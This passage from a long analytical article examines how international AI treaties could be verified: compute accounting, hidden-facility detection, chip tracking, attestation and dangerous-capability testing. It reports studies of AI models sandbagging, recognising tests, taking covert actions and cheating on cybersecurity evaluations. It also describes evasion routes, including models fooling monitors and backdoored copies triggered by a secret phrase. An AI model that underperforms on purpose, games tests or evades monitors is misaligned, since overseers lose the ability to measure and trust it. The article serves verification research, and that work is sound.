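Narrower promises need fewer checks. If a treaty caps how many AI chips a state may own, inspectors need only rule out hidden clusters, because the cap doesn't depend on what the chips do. If a state promises another country access to a particular model, inspectors need only confirm that the answers come from that model and not a cheaper substitute. Under a treaty that limits only training, inspectors could skip the details of deployment, provided they could tell how much compute went to training and how much to deployment. Case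 B restricts both, so verifying it requires meeting all four subgoals.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that could cover all four subgoals on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The programs, models and data that a chip handles | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
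| Network taps | A random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning, deliberately or not | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
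| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Agencies already do this work; effectiveness unclear |

Features inside the chips give the most direct view of what the chips are doing. Secure boot, for example, aims to stop a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Approved software could then make the chip keep a signed record of its work, a form of attestation. But hardware security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security module despite its high certification. Chip owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

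Network taps and analog sensors avoid part of this problem, because both sides can vet a simple separate device more easily than an advanced chip. Installers could also fit some versions to chips already in use. But the most precise monitoring might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices, and a tap reveals little if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key.

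Neither taps nor sensors record everything, so inspectors would also re-run random segments of the declared work on chips they trust. If a declared training run happened, repeating a segment should give roughly the declared result. A cheater might be able to forge records of a run that never took place, and inspectors would need further tests to detect the forgery.

The three layers that depend on people require little new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Gemini. Any of them might have noticed a serious violation. To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees. An employee could also read the parts of her employer's declaration that cover work she knows about, on a screen that neither side's representative can see. She might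 notice that the declaration omits a project she worked on.

A state would probably involve far fewer people in a secret run, and it could choose them for loyalty and keep them under surveillance. The number of possible witnesses will also fall if AI systems take over more of the engineering. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but the paper does not recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

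One layer can detect what another misses. If two independent layers each had a 0.3 chance of exposing a hidden facility, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 0.51. People can also reveal attempts to defeat the technical layers, since somebody has to tamper with the chips or forge the records. But the six layers are probably not all independent. A competent security service that stops employees from reporting violations will also coach them for interviews and watch them for contact with foreign spies, which could weaken three layers at once.

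### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors would need a way to tell whether a known facility did more computing than its owner declared. Baker and colleagues call their method compute accounting. It resembles a financial audit, with chip-hours in place of money. Inspectors measure how much computing the facility did, work out how much the declared jobs needed, and examine the difference. Chips suit this purpose better than other inputs to AI because data and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has many other uses.

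Suppose a declared facility ran 100,000 chips all year, a total of 36.5 million chip-days. Each chip could in theory perform 10^15 operations a second, and the inspectors believe that good software achieves 40% of this. The owner declares work amounting to 9 × 10^26 operations, and the inspectors confirm that figure. The work should have taken about 26 million chip-days, which leaves roughly 10.5 million unexplained, enough for another 3.6 × 10^26 operations. This is about a third of the treaty's threshold, so three such facilities working together could exceed it.

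The result depends heavily on the 40% utilisation figure. If the owner's engineers had secretly reached 50%, the declared work would have taken only about 21 million chip-days, and the facility could have performed 6.8 × 10^26 undeclared operations, almost twice as many as at 40%. Actual utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the software and the type of work.

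Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume declared work runs efficiently. This makes undeclared work harder to hide, but an honest owner with inefficient software will appear to have computing time it can't explain. They suggest offering such owners technical help, perhaps for a fee, since more efficient software would also lower the owners' power bills.

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips used. If P is a chip's power draw in watts and e is the number of operations it performs per joule, the total is the integral of P × e over time. Power is easy to measure, but e changes with the type of work, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, it found that speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Training software also repeats some calculations, because this can be faster than retrieving stored results, so the chips perform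 more operations than the declared model requires.

Another approach is to compare power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. A cheat might still find a way to finish the declared job early while imitating its pattern, and Baker and colleagues list this as a problem for further research.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making some of the accounting unnecessary. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send much less. Inspectors could therefore limit chips to groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the connections, but would not need to see any code.

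Chips built only for running finished models could serve the same purpose. MIRI notes that the market for these chips has grown since 2024, but warns that a determined state might still train models on them. The treaty would need chips deliberately designed to make training impossible.

### Looking for hidden facilities

A hidden facility would need about 100,000 of the chips described in Case B to complete a run at the threshold in nine months. If each used one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the site would draw 100 megawatts and release nearly all of it as heat.

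In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe several ways to detect an undeclared data centre without the suspect state's permission. Analysts can look for cooling equipment in satellite images, heat in infrared ones, and unexplained power use. Customs records may show that the state imports more AI chips than its declared facilities need, and banks can flag large purchases of specialised hardware. Whistleblowers might supply information that these sources lack.

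The same paper describes a way to evade each method. A state could build underground and pump the heat into a lake, place the data centre inside a power station, buy through shell companies, or use older or domestically made chips. It could also divide the work among, for example, twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw five megawatts, on the same assumption as before, and could pass for an ordinary factory.

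For this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, so inspectors could record them there and track them until they are destroyed. Inspectors could do much of this with visits and security cameras. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could estimate a chip factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A large gap between that estimate and the declared output would need an explanation.

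Chips could also report their own locations. Servers in known places would send messages to a chip and time its signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But if the state extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, a machine elsewhere can reply in its place.

Tracking chips from the factory would not cover those sold before the treaty began. Inspectors would have to locate these through sales records and visits, and a state that had been buying quietly for years would have a head start. A party could also rent data centres in countries outside the treaty, where its partners would have no right to inspect them. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states.

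They treat satellite pictures and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements, since a careful state could avoid both. But avoiding them can create new witnesses. For example, only a few companies have built data centres under water, so a state that hired one to hide from satellites would be revealing the project to that company's staff.

### How soon any of this could work

In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They expect new features inside AI chips to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute, but think separate monitoring devices might take only several months of focused work.

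Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. They too say that most methods they describe need years of research. One exception is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it. They estimate engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

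Much of the difference comes from each report's assumptions about how intrusive inspections will be. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may cover that work, so the checks have to protect secrets from the start. Governments willing to let foreign inspectors examine their data centres could start much sooner. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to agree to that without a serious scare first.

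The estimate of several months seems plausible for designing a simple device and getting the first ones working, but too short for equipping a whole country's data centres, because Baker and colleagues think the most precise checks might require millions of devices. Their own paper gives no date. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they want leading security experts to attack the equipment before anyone relies on it.

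Researchers disagree about how much verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers of verification, though they call the effectiveness of each unclear. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Harack and colleagues consider methods that depend on personnel too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves, and they see only limited use for spying to learn what computations a rival is running. Their caution seems right for the most important scenario in Case B, a secret run by a government that already knows how to keep its staff quiet. Wasil and colleagues take a position in between, calling the methods that need no permission a valuable starting point but poor at detecting violations in software or deliberate concealment.

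Agreement among these four reports is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones, because the same people contributed to several of them. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's, and Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for suggestions. All four reports study what might work, and were written without a finished system to test.

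Parts of the system have had some testing. Baker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with a method for checking records of AI training, and a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure monitoring hardware of the kind Scher and Thiergart recommend, and expected another $2–10 million after a 2025 announcement. In 2026 MIRI still listed secure chips and trusted computing facilities as targets for research, though its summary is based on a 2024 paper and may omit some later advances.

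### When a firm breaks the treaty

If inspectors find an undeclared run, they still have to work out whether the developer, the cloud company that rented out the chips, or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues would use reporting duties for this. A cloud company can watch its customers more closely than foreign inspectors can, and a government can do the same on its own territory, so they should usually notice a violation first. Suspicion falls on the customer if the cloud company reports it, but if inspectors find a run that nobody has reported, they have reason to suspect the company and the government as well.

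This reasoning can go wrong in both directions. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips from each of five cloud companies and connects them for one run. Each company sees only a fifth of the work, which is below the threshold, so it may honestly have nothing to report. The government could spot the run only by combining rental records from all five. Conversely, a government that ordered the run could wait until the inspectors were close and then report the developer as a rogue.

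The parties could avoid some arguments about intent by making each state responsible for reporting, so that an unreported run would be a breach whether or not the government knew about it. A careless state and a dishonest one would then have broken the same rule, but the other parties could still respond to them differently.

The first evidence will often be ambiguous. A facility might be unable to account for 10% of its chip-hours, or an employee might make a claim that nobody can confirm. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly burdensome responses. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control, and then concentrate their checks on the suspicious facility. If doubts remained, they could ask for more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the state switch off some of its clusters during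 the investigation.

### Smaller amounts of compute

The six layers are for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. In three months, 5,000 of the Case B chips would complete about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, about a sixtieth of the treaty's threshold. A run big enough to break the first rule would therefore be well within the layers' scope. The second rule concerns large-scale deployment, which is also within their scope.

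Treaty verification does not cover a group that runs a copy of a dangerous model on a few dozen chips. Even a single user might do serious harm with that copy, if that user is building a biological weapon. But covering such small groups would mean inspecting ordinary consumers, because 100 powerful gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100s. Sensors would probably miss the activity because it would fall within their margin of error, and few people would know about it. Chip features and network taps might do better, for example by keeping the weights encrypted so that only approved chips could run the model.

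Even a treaty that covers only large runs will work for only a limited time. Chips are becoming faster and algorithms more efficient, so the same capability takes less hardware each year. If the requirement halved every year, a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 3,000 after five years, which is near the bottom of the range these methods can cover.

Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't prevent violations indefinitely, but they think it could let governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also agree to slow AI chip production, though Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

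## Testing a party that may be hiding something

The dangerous-capability test in Case B could pass a dangerous model by mistake or because somebody arranged for it to pass. More testing is a good way to catch mistakes but does much less against an arranged result, and the inspectors would not know in advance which they faced.

### Error and concealment

An error is equally likely whether or not anyone is looking. Suppose the bank's assistant in Case A leaks an address once in every 2,000 messages. If the test messages resemble the ones customers send, it will leak about as often in the test as after the launch. A longer test then gives the bank a better estimate of the leak rate and more leaks to study and repair.

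Testers can measure the failure rate in the test, t, but not the failure rate in use, u. If the failures are errors, the two rates are roughly equal, so t is a good estimate of u. Concealment makes t lower than u, and testing with more prompts then gives a more precise value of t without showing how large the difference is. For example, a model that hides an ability in every test will pass whether testers use 300 prompts or 300 million.

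Concealment could come from the party that submits the system. That party could hand over a weaker version than the one it uses, prepare the model for questions the party has already seen, or restrict what the testers may examine. In Case B, the party could be a company, a government, or both working together.

The model itself is the other source. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model performs worse on a test than it can, whether or not its developer intended this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview of the problem, suggests that a model might do this on a dangerous-capability test because showing the ability could lead to closer scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. On a test of conduct, the model would instead appear more honest or cooperative than it is in use. Developers could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example if a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous ability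 only hid it.

If only the model is hiding something, its developer, like the bank in Case A, has good reason to want accurate results. If the state is hiding something, the testers depend on a building, machines and staff that the state controls. A bad result looks the same in either case, so inspectors who discover a hidden ability would still have to find out who hid it.

### What 300 clean answers show

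Suppose inspectors give a model 300 prompts, more than IMDA suggests for a wide topic, and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Like the bank's figure for leaks, this one covers only prompts similar to those tested, and it assumes that the model responds to the test prompts as it would in ordinary use. Even then, 1% is a high rate for a serious failure. A model that answers ten million messages a day could fail almost 100,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result.

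Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a behaviour appears on one test prompt in a million, 300 prompts have about a 0.03% chance of showing it. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would need about three million prompts.

The average failure rate may also be the wrong thing to measure. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million is a minor fault if the prompts that cause it are scattered at random, but a developer who knows which prompts cause it can produce it every time. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a tester who uses random prompts can't tell them apart.

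### Checking a list of declared work

Inspectors also have to sample when they check declarations. A state in Case B might declare 1,000 computing workloads in a year, too many to examine one by one. Nuclear inspectors have a formula for this kind of problem:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of declared items, d is the number of false ones, b is the risk the inspectors will accept of missing all the false ones, and n is the number of items they must check.

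If inspectors choose n of the N items at random, they miss any particular false item with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all d false items with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to the accepted risk, b, and solving for n gives the formula. With 1,000 workloads, 10 of them false, and an accepted risk of 5%, the inspectors must check about 259.

| False workloads among 1,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
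|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

A party that cheats is therefore better off making one large false entry than a hundred small ones. Inspectors in Case B could partly counter this by checking every large workload and sampling only the rest, because a single entry that hides a run above the treaty's threshold must itself be large.

The formula assumes that checking a false workload always exposes it. If it does so only 80% of the time, the inspectors in the example need about 324 checks, not 259. They must also choose which workloads to check at random, after the state has finished its list, because a state that can predict the choice will put its false entries elsewhere.

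Inspectors who sample from the list of training runs cannot find a run that is missing from it, even if they check all 1,000 entries. To find unlisted runs, they need to account for chip-hours and search for undeclared facilities.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

*Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode by Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), covers the problem of making AI safety evaluations proof against deception. Its description calls this the "Volkswagen problem," after the manufacturer that defeated a product test for years.

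The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that every car sold in the United States meets emission standards. In the laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure pollutants in its exhaust, including nitrogen oxides. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised this test. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the signals it used included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure.

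The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced their effect in normal driving. The laboratory accurately measured how the car behaved on the rollers, and the EPA had no reason to think it behaved differently on the road.

The people who exposed the gap had hoped to show that the cars were clean. The non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to use diesel cars sold in America to convince European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. The centre proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

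From March to May 2013, the researchers tested three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on set routes in California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* adds that they drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, so the road and laboratory results could be compared.

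One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 on the road, and another did so by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) delivered the report to the ICCT on 15 May 2014.

The road tests did not prove that anyone had cheated. Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all raise a car's emissions, and a fault in the exhaust system could also have explained the figures. Researchers had already measured high road emissions from diesel cars in Europe. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated, and Volkswagen began a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report, its engineers admitted using a "defeat device". CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*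 says the admission came after both agencies had demanded an explanation.

The first notice covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a final total of about 590,000, including larger models that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

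A $69,000 project could uncover this because the researchers could get the cars and drive them where they liked without Volkswagen's permission, and Volkswagen did not know which drives were tests. The regulators could then demand answers because Volkswagen needed their certificates to sell cars. A rival state in Case B could similarly test a publicly available model as an ordinary customer. It could not do this with a model that a government keeps for its own use, and it would have much less power to extract an admission than the regulators had.

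### Looking for models that sandbag

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether testers can detect sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the experiment as a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do worse than they could on at least one test. The team could restore these two models' full performance with a password, which proved that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though some had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion.

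The second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the first team had made them. In the first phase, it had 160 hours of work and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models (train them further). To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each honest model.

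| Model | Truth | Testers' probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have classified three correctly by calling every model honest. After the first phase they declared Cedar the only model fit for deployment, although it was sandbagging on all five tests. Yew was essentially a copy of the small, trusted model they had received for comparison, but they were 95% sure it was hiding something. The rules may have encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but an inspectorate with this record would have cleared one developer that was cheating and accused three that were honest.

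Looking inside the models helped somewhat. The testers used probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as using double negatives, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning was far more effective. The testers trained a model on one correct answer from a test, then gave it the whole test again. This restored Cedar's full performance. They ran out of time to try it on the only test where Oak was sandbagging, but a later trial raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tests had no effect on Oak, so inspectors would need to train on the right subject.

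But the training sometimes improved honest models too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the testers kept suspecting it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

That conclusion suits Case B because the treaty's test measures ability. Inspectors could treat the score after fine-tuning as the real one without proving why the first score was lower. They would need to make sure that the example doesn't just teach the model the answer. In one of the experiment's tests, the model played noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way, so it could win every game by copying the moves in the example.

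The experiment was small: one team of testers examined ten models, including five simpler ones in a practice round, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues therefore offer no general detection rate. They also warn that fine-tuning might work less well on models that sandbag without having been trained to. But a dishonest developer would train a model to sandbag, so the design fits treaty verification better than it fits the bank's problem.

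Evidence that models sandbag without anyone arranging it is much weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If the transcripts were a random sample, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.11%. That limit would apply only to sandbagging the monitor can detect, and the monitor looked for intentions that models had written out in their reasoning. AISI accepts that it could have missed other cases.

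The same report confirms that models can sandbag when instructed to, subtly enough to fool automated monitors. With small models, probes worked well on both easy and difficult tasks, while monitors that read only the output did worse as difficulty rose. Both became less accurate with a larger model that had to use tools, perhaps because deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes when a model makes many mistakes anyway.

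### Models that recognise a test

A test can mislead even when a model isn't hiding an ability, because the model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and AISI saw it in a few of its 2,700 transcripts.

Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, ranging from simple chats to complex work with tools. Leading models were surprisingly good at the task, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they do so unasked or what they do as a result.

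Apollo Research and OpenAI examined that second question in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, and trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid them. In 26 evaluations unlike the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

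The true improvement behind the fall from 13% to 0.4% may well be large, but the test can't show how large, because the rate in use could be higher than the rate in the test. A regulator who saw only those two figures would miss this and think the problem almost solved.

The findings on 2026 models point in the same direction, though much of what follows is second-hand. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum review, notes that reviews of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo and the research organisation METR both raised the issue. According to a forum comment in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo gave the model's strong awareness of being evaluated as one reason it could not assess the model properly.

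*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that the later Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes most of the rise to more frequent refusals and different wording, not to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. The forum review makes a more worrying claim, that Mythos sometimes acted as though it had recognised a test while its written reasoning contained no trace of this. If so, counting comments and monitoring written reasoning will both miss part of the problem.

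### Secret questions, deeper access and repeated tests

Testers can restore much of a test's value by keeping their questions secret, examining the system more deeply and testing it again, if the model is available and its owner cooperates. These measures help less when the owner is the one hiding something.

Secrecy matters because a developer who knows the test questions can prepare a model for them without changing how it handles similar questions. Project Moonshot's ready-made test sets are public, including its 100 prompts about weapons of mass destruction. This is convenient for a bank that wants to find faults in its own system, but it makes the sets a poor basis for judging treaty compliance, because a state that wants to pass can prepare for them.

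Models can also look for the answers themselves. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions. GPT-5.4 cheated in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

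Unlike sandbagging, which lowers a score, cheating of this kind raises it, so in Case B it could make a harmless model look dangerous. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep such results out of its published figures, which is slow. A treaty inspectorate would have to correct for scores that are too high as well as too low, and a state that failed the test could readily argue that its model had merely cheated.

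Testing bodies already keep some questions private. AISI's biology and chemistry tests each contain more than 280 unpublished questions. Keeping questions private is harder under a treaty, because each party will want to see the test before agreeing to it. The parties could agree on the subjects and difficulty, then let a neutral body write a large pool of questions and draw from it at random.

Even a large pool of test questions would run out, because inspectors have to assume the state has read any question they put to a model on the state's own machines. If each test uses 300 questions, a pool of 10,000 is enough for 33 tests. Testing five models four times a year would use up the pool in about 20 months.

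Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop an AI system from recognising that it is being tested, because unfamiliar questions can still look like a test. The EPA handled this problem better in its response to Volkswagen. A week after the violation notice, Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned manufacturers that the agency might test any vehicle in any conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. Software that recognises one fixed procedure is little help against such varied tests. A dangerous-capability test is harder to disguise as normal use, because very few ordinary users ask for help with a biological weapon. Inspectors could instead test harmless-looking pieces of the laboratory work, but they would then have to judge whether skill at those pieces adds up to the dangerous ability.

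Deeper access has the best experimental support, since a single example from a stronger model restored Cedar's performance. The inspectors in Case B would often be testing the strongest model in existence, so human experts would have to write the example. If the subject is biological weapons, a correct example is dangerous, and inspectors would have to bring it into a rival's data centre.

The state would also have to allow the training, and a refusal would prove little, because honest states also have secrets to protect. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four grades of audit. Only the highest is meant to rule out serious deception by the audited company, and they say it is not yet feasible.

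Repeated testing helps only if each test has a fresh chance of catching the cheat. If one test has a 40% chance of exposing a hidden ability, three independent tests together have a 78% chance. But if the model detects all three in the same way, the chance stays at 40%, and more tests of the same kind would not raise it. Volkswagen's diesel Jetta held certificates for every model year from 2009 to 2015, and its cheating software worked as well in the last year as in the first.

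Repeated checks are more useful if the conditions change, especially if some checks take place during ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits, mainly to keep up with changes in the AI systems. The same monitoring could serve as the equivalent of a road test for cars. If a model regularly solves problems for customers that it failed to solve for the inspectors, the inspectors have found a gap between t and u and can ask the state to explain it. Monitoring would not reveal this gap if the state never gave customers access to the ability it was hiding.

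## Proving which model was tested and that the test was run as agreed

Imagine that the inspectors in Case B report that a model passed the dangerous-capability test. Their report is evidence that the state kept the treaty only if three claims are true:

- the test claim: the declared model produced the answers that the inspectors scored
- the deployment claim: the same model serves the public
- the training claim: the state trained that model in the way it declared

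The testing firm in Case A can take all three on trust. It sends its messages to an address the bank supplied and assumes the assistant behind it is the one the bank will launch. If the bank supplied the wrong version, it would be paying for a report on the wrong product, and its customers would find the leaks later. The training claim hardly matters, because the bank promised nothing about training and may well rent the model from a company that keeps the details secret.

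A state in Case B could gain from lying in any of the three claims. It could pass the inspectors' questions to a weaker model, replace the model after the test, or declare a run of 9 × 10^26 operations when it used twice that many. Exposing each lie requires different evidence, so even a perfect proof of the test claim would not verify the other two.

### A fingerprint for the model file

A hash function turns a file of any size, such as a model's weights, into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single number in the file gives a different one, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. A state can publish the hash of its model and keep the model secret. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because if the state swaps the file later, the new file's hash won't match the published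 one. If the state adds a secret random number to the file before hashing it, a spy with a stolen copy of the model can't use the published hash to confirm that the copy is the model the state committed to.

A commitment depends on the hash function being sound, which is fairly safe to assume. It also depends on somebody trustworthy having hashed the file that is actually running, which is harder to ensure. A state could publish the correct hash of a weak model and run a strong one.

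Even harmless changes to a model change its hash. For example, companies often serve a compressed copy of a model, with its numbers rounded to save money. The copy may give nearly the same answers, but the treaty would have to specify whether its different hash means it needs its own test. The commitment should also cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which the state could alter without touching the model file.

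### What attestation adds

Attestation connects the hash to a running machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in a secure enclave, an environment that a chip keeps separate from the rest of the computer. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

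When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes the hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip then signs a report listing all the hashes. An inspector first sends the enclave a new random number, which has to appear in the signed report, so the host can't pass off an old report as new. The inspector compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends in the test questions only if all the hashes match. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates at each start and destroys at the end.

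A matching hash is useful only if the inspector knows what the software does. The inspector therefore needs the source code and a way to build it that produces exactly the same file every time. This is awkward if either side's code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an agreed list. The list can include multiplying two tables of numbers, but not sending data over the network.

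They claim that cheating would still be possible with enclaves, but only if the company running the computers colluded with the company that made the chips. That is reassuring for a firm that rents machines from a cloud provider, but much less so under a treaty, because a government may own the data centre and have legal power over the chipmaker. China would have to trust the American companies Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. The lowest layers of software on Intel and AMD processors are also closed, so inspectors can't rebuild them and have to trust the manufacturer.

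Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the deployment claim by running the model in an enclave both during the test and in ordinary use, and confirming that the code and weights are the same. Every machine that serves the public would then need to provide an attestation, and the inspectors would need to know about every such machine. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, and find it more promising to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving one data centre and to watch that data centre closely.

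### Matching models by their answers

Inspectors could also compare a tested model with a deployed one by measuring how often each gives particular replies. A language model chooses each word partly at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Two models that seem equally good will therefore still differ in these frequencies, which can serve as a statistical signature.

Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question 70% of the time, and inspectors suspect that the public service runs a substitute that would answer "yes" 60% of the time. They need about 240 replies from the service to tell which model it runs, with a 5% risk of mistaking either model for the other. If the substitute answers "yes" 69% of the time, they need about 23,000. In practice they would combine many questions, so they would need fewer replies to each one.

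Some evidence suggests that comparing a service's answers with those of a reference model can reveal a changed model when the company isn't trying to defeat the test. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different distributions of answers from the weights Meta had released. The likely explanations are fairly innocent, such as compression to save money.

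A state that expects the comparison can defeat it. It could send ordinary questions to the tested model and reserve another model for chosen users. It could also train a copy that behaves differently only after a secret phrase and matches on every other question. Even an honest state might fail a strict comparison, because the same weights can give slightly different results on different chips. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

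Still, the comparison is cheap and needs no permission when the model is sold publicly. It is probably most useful for catching careless substitutions and deciding where to investigate further.

### Re-running part of the training

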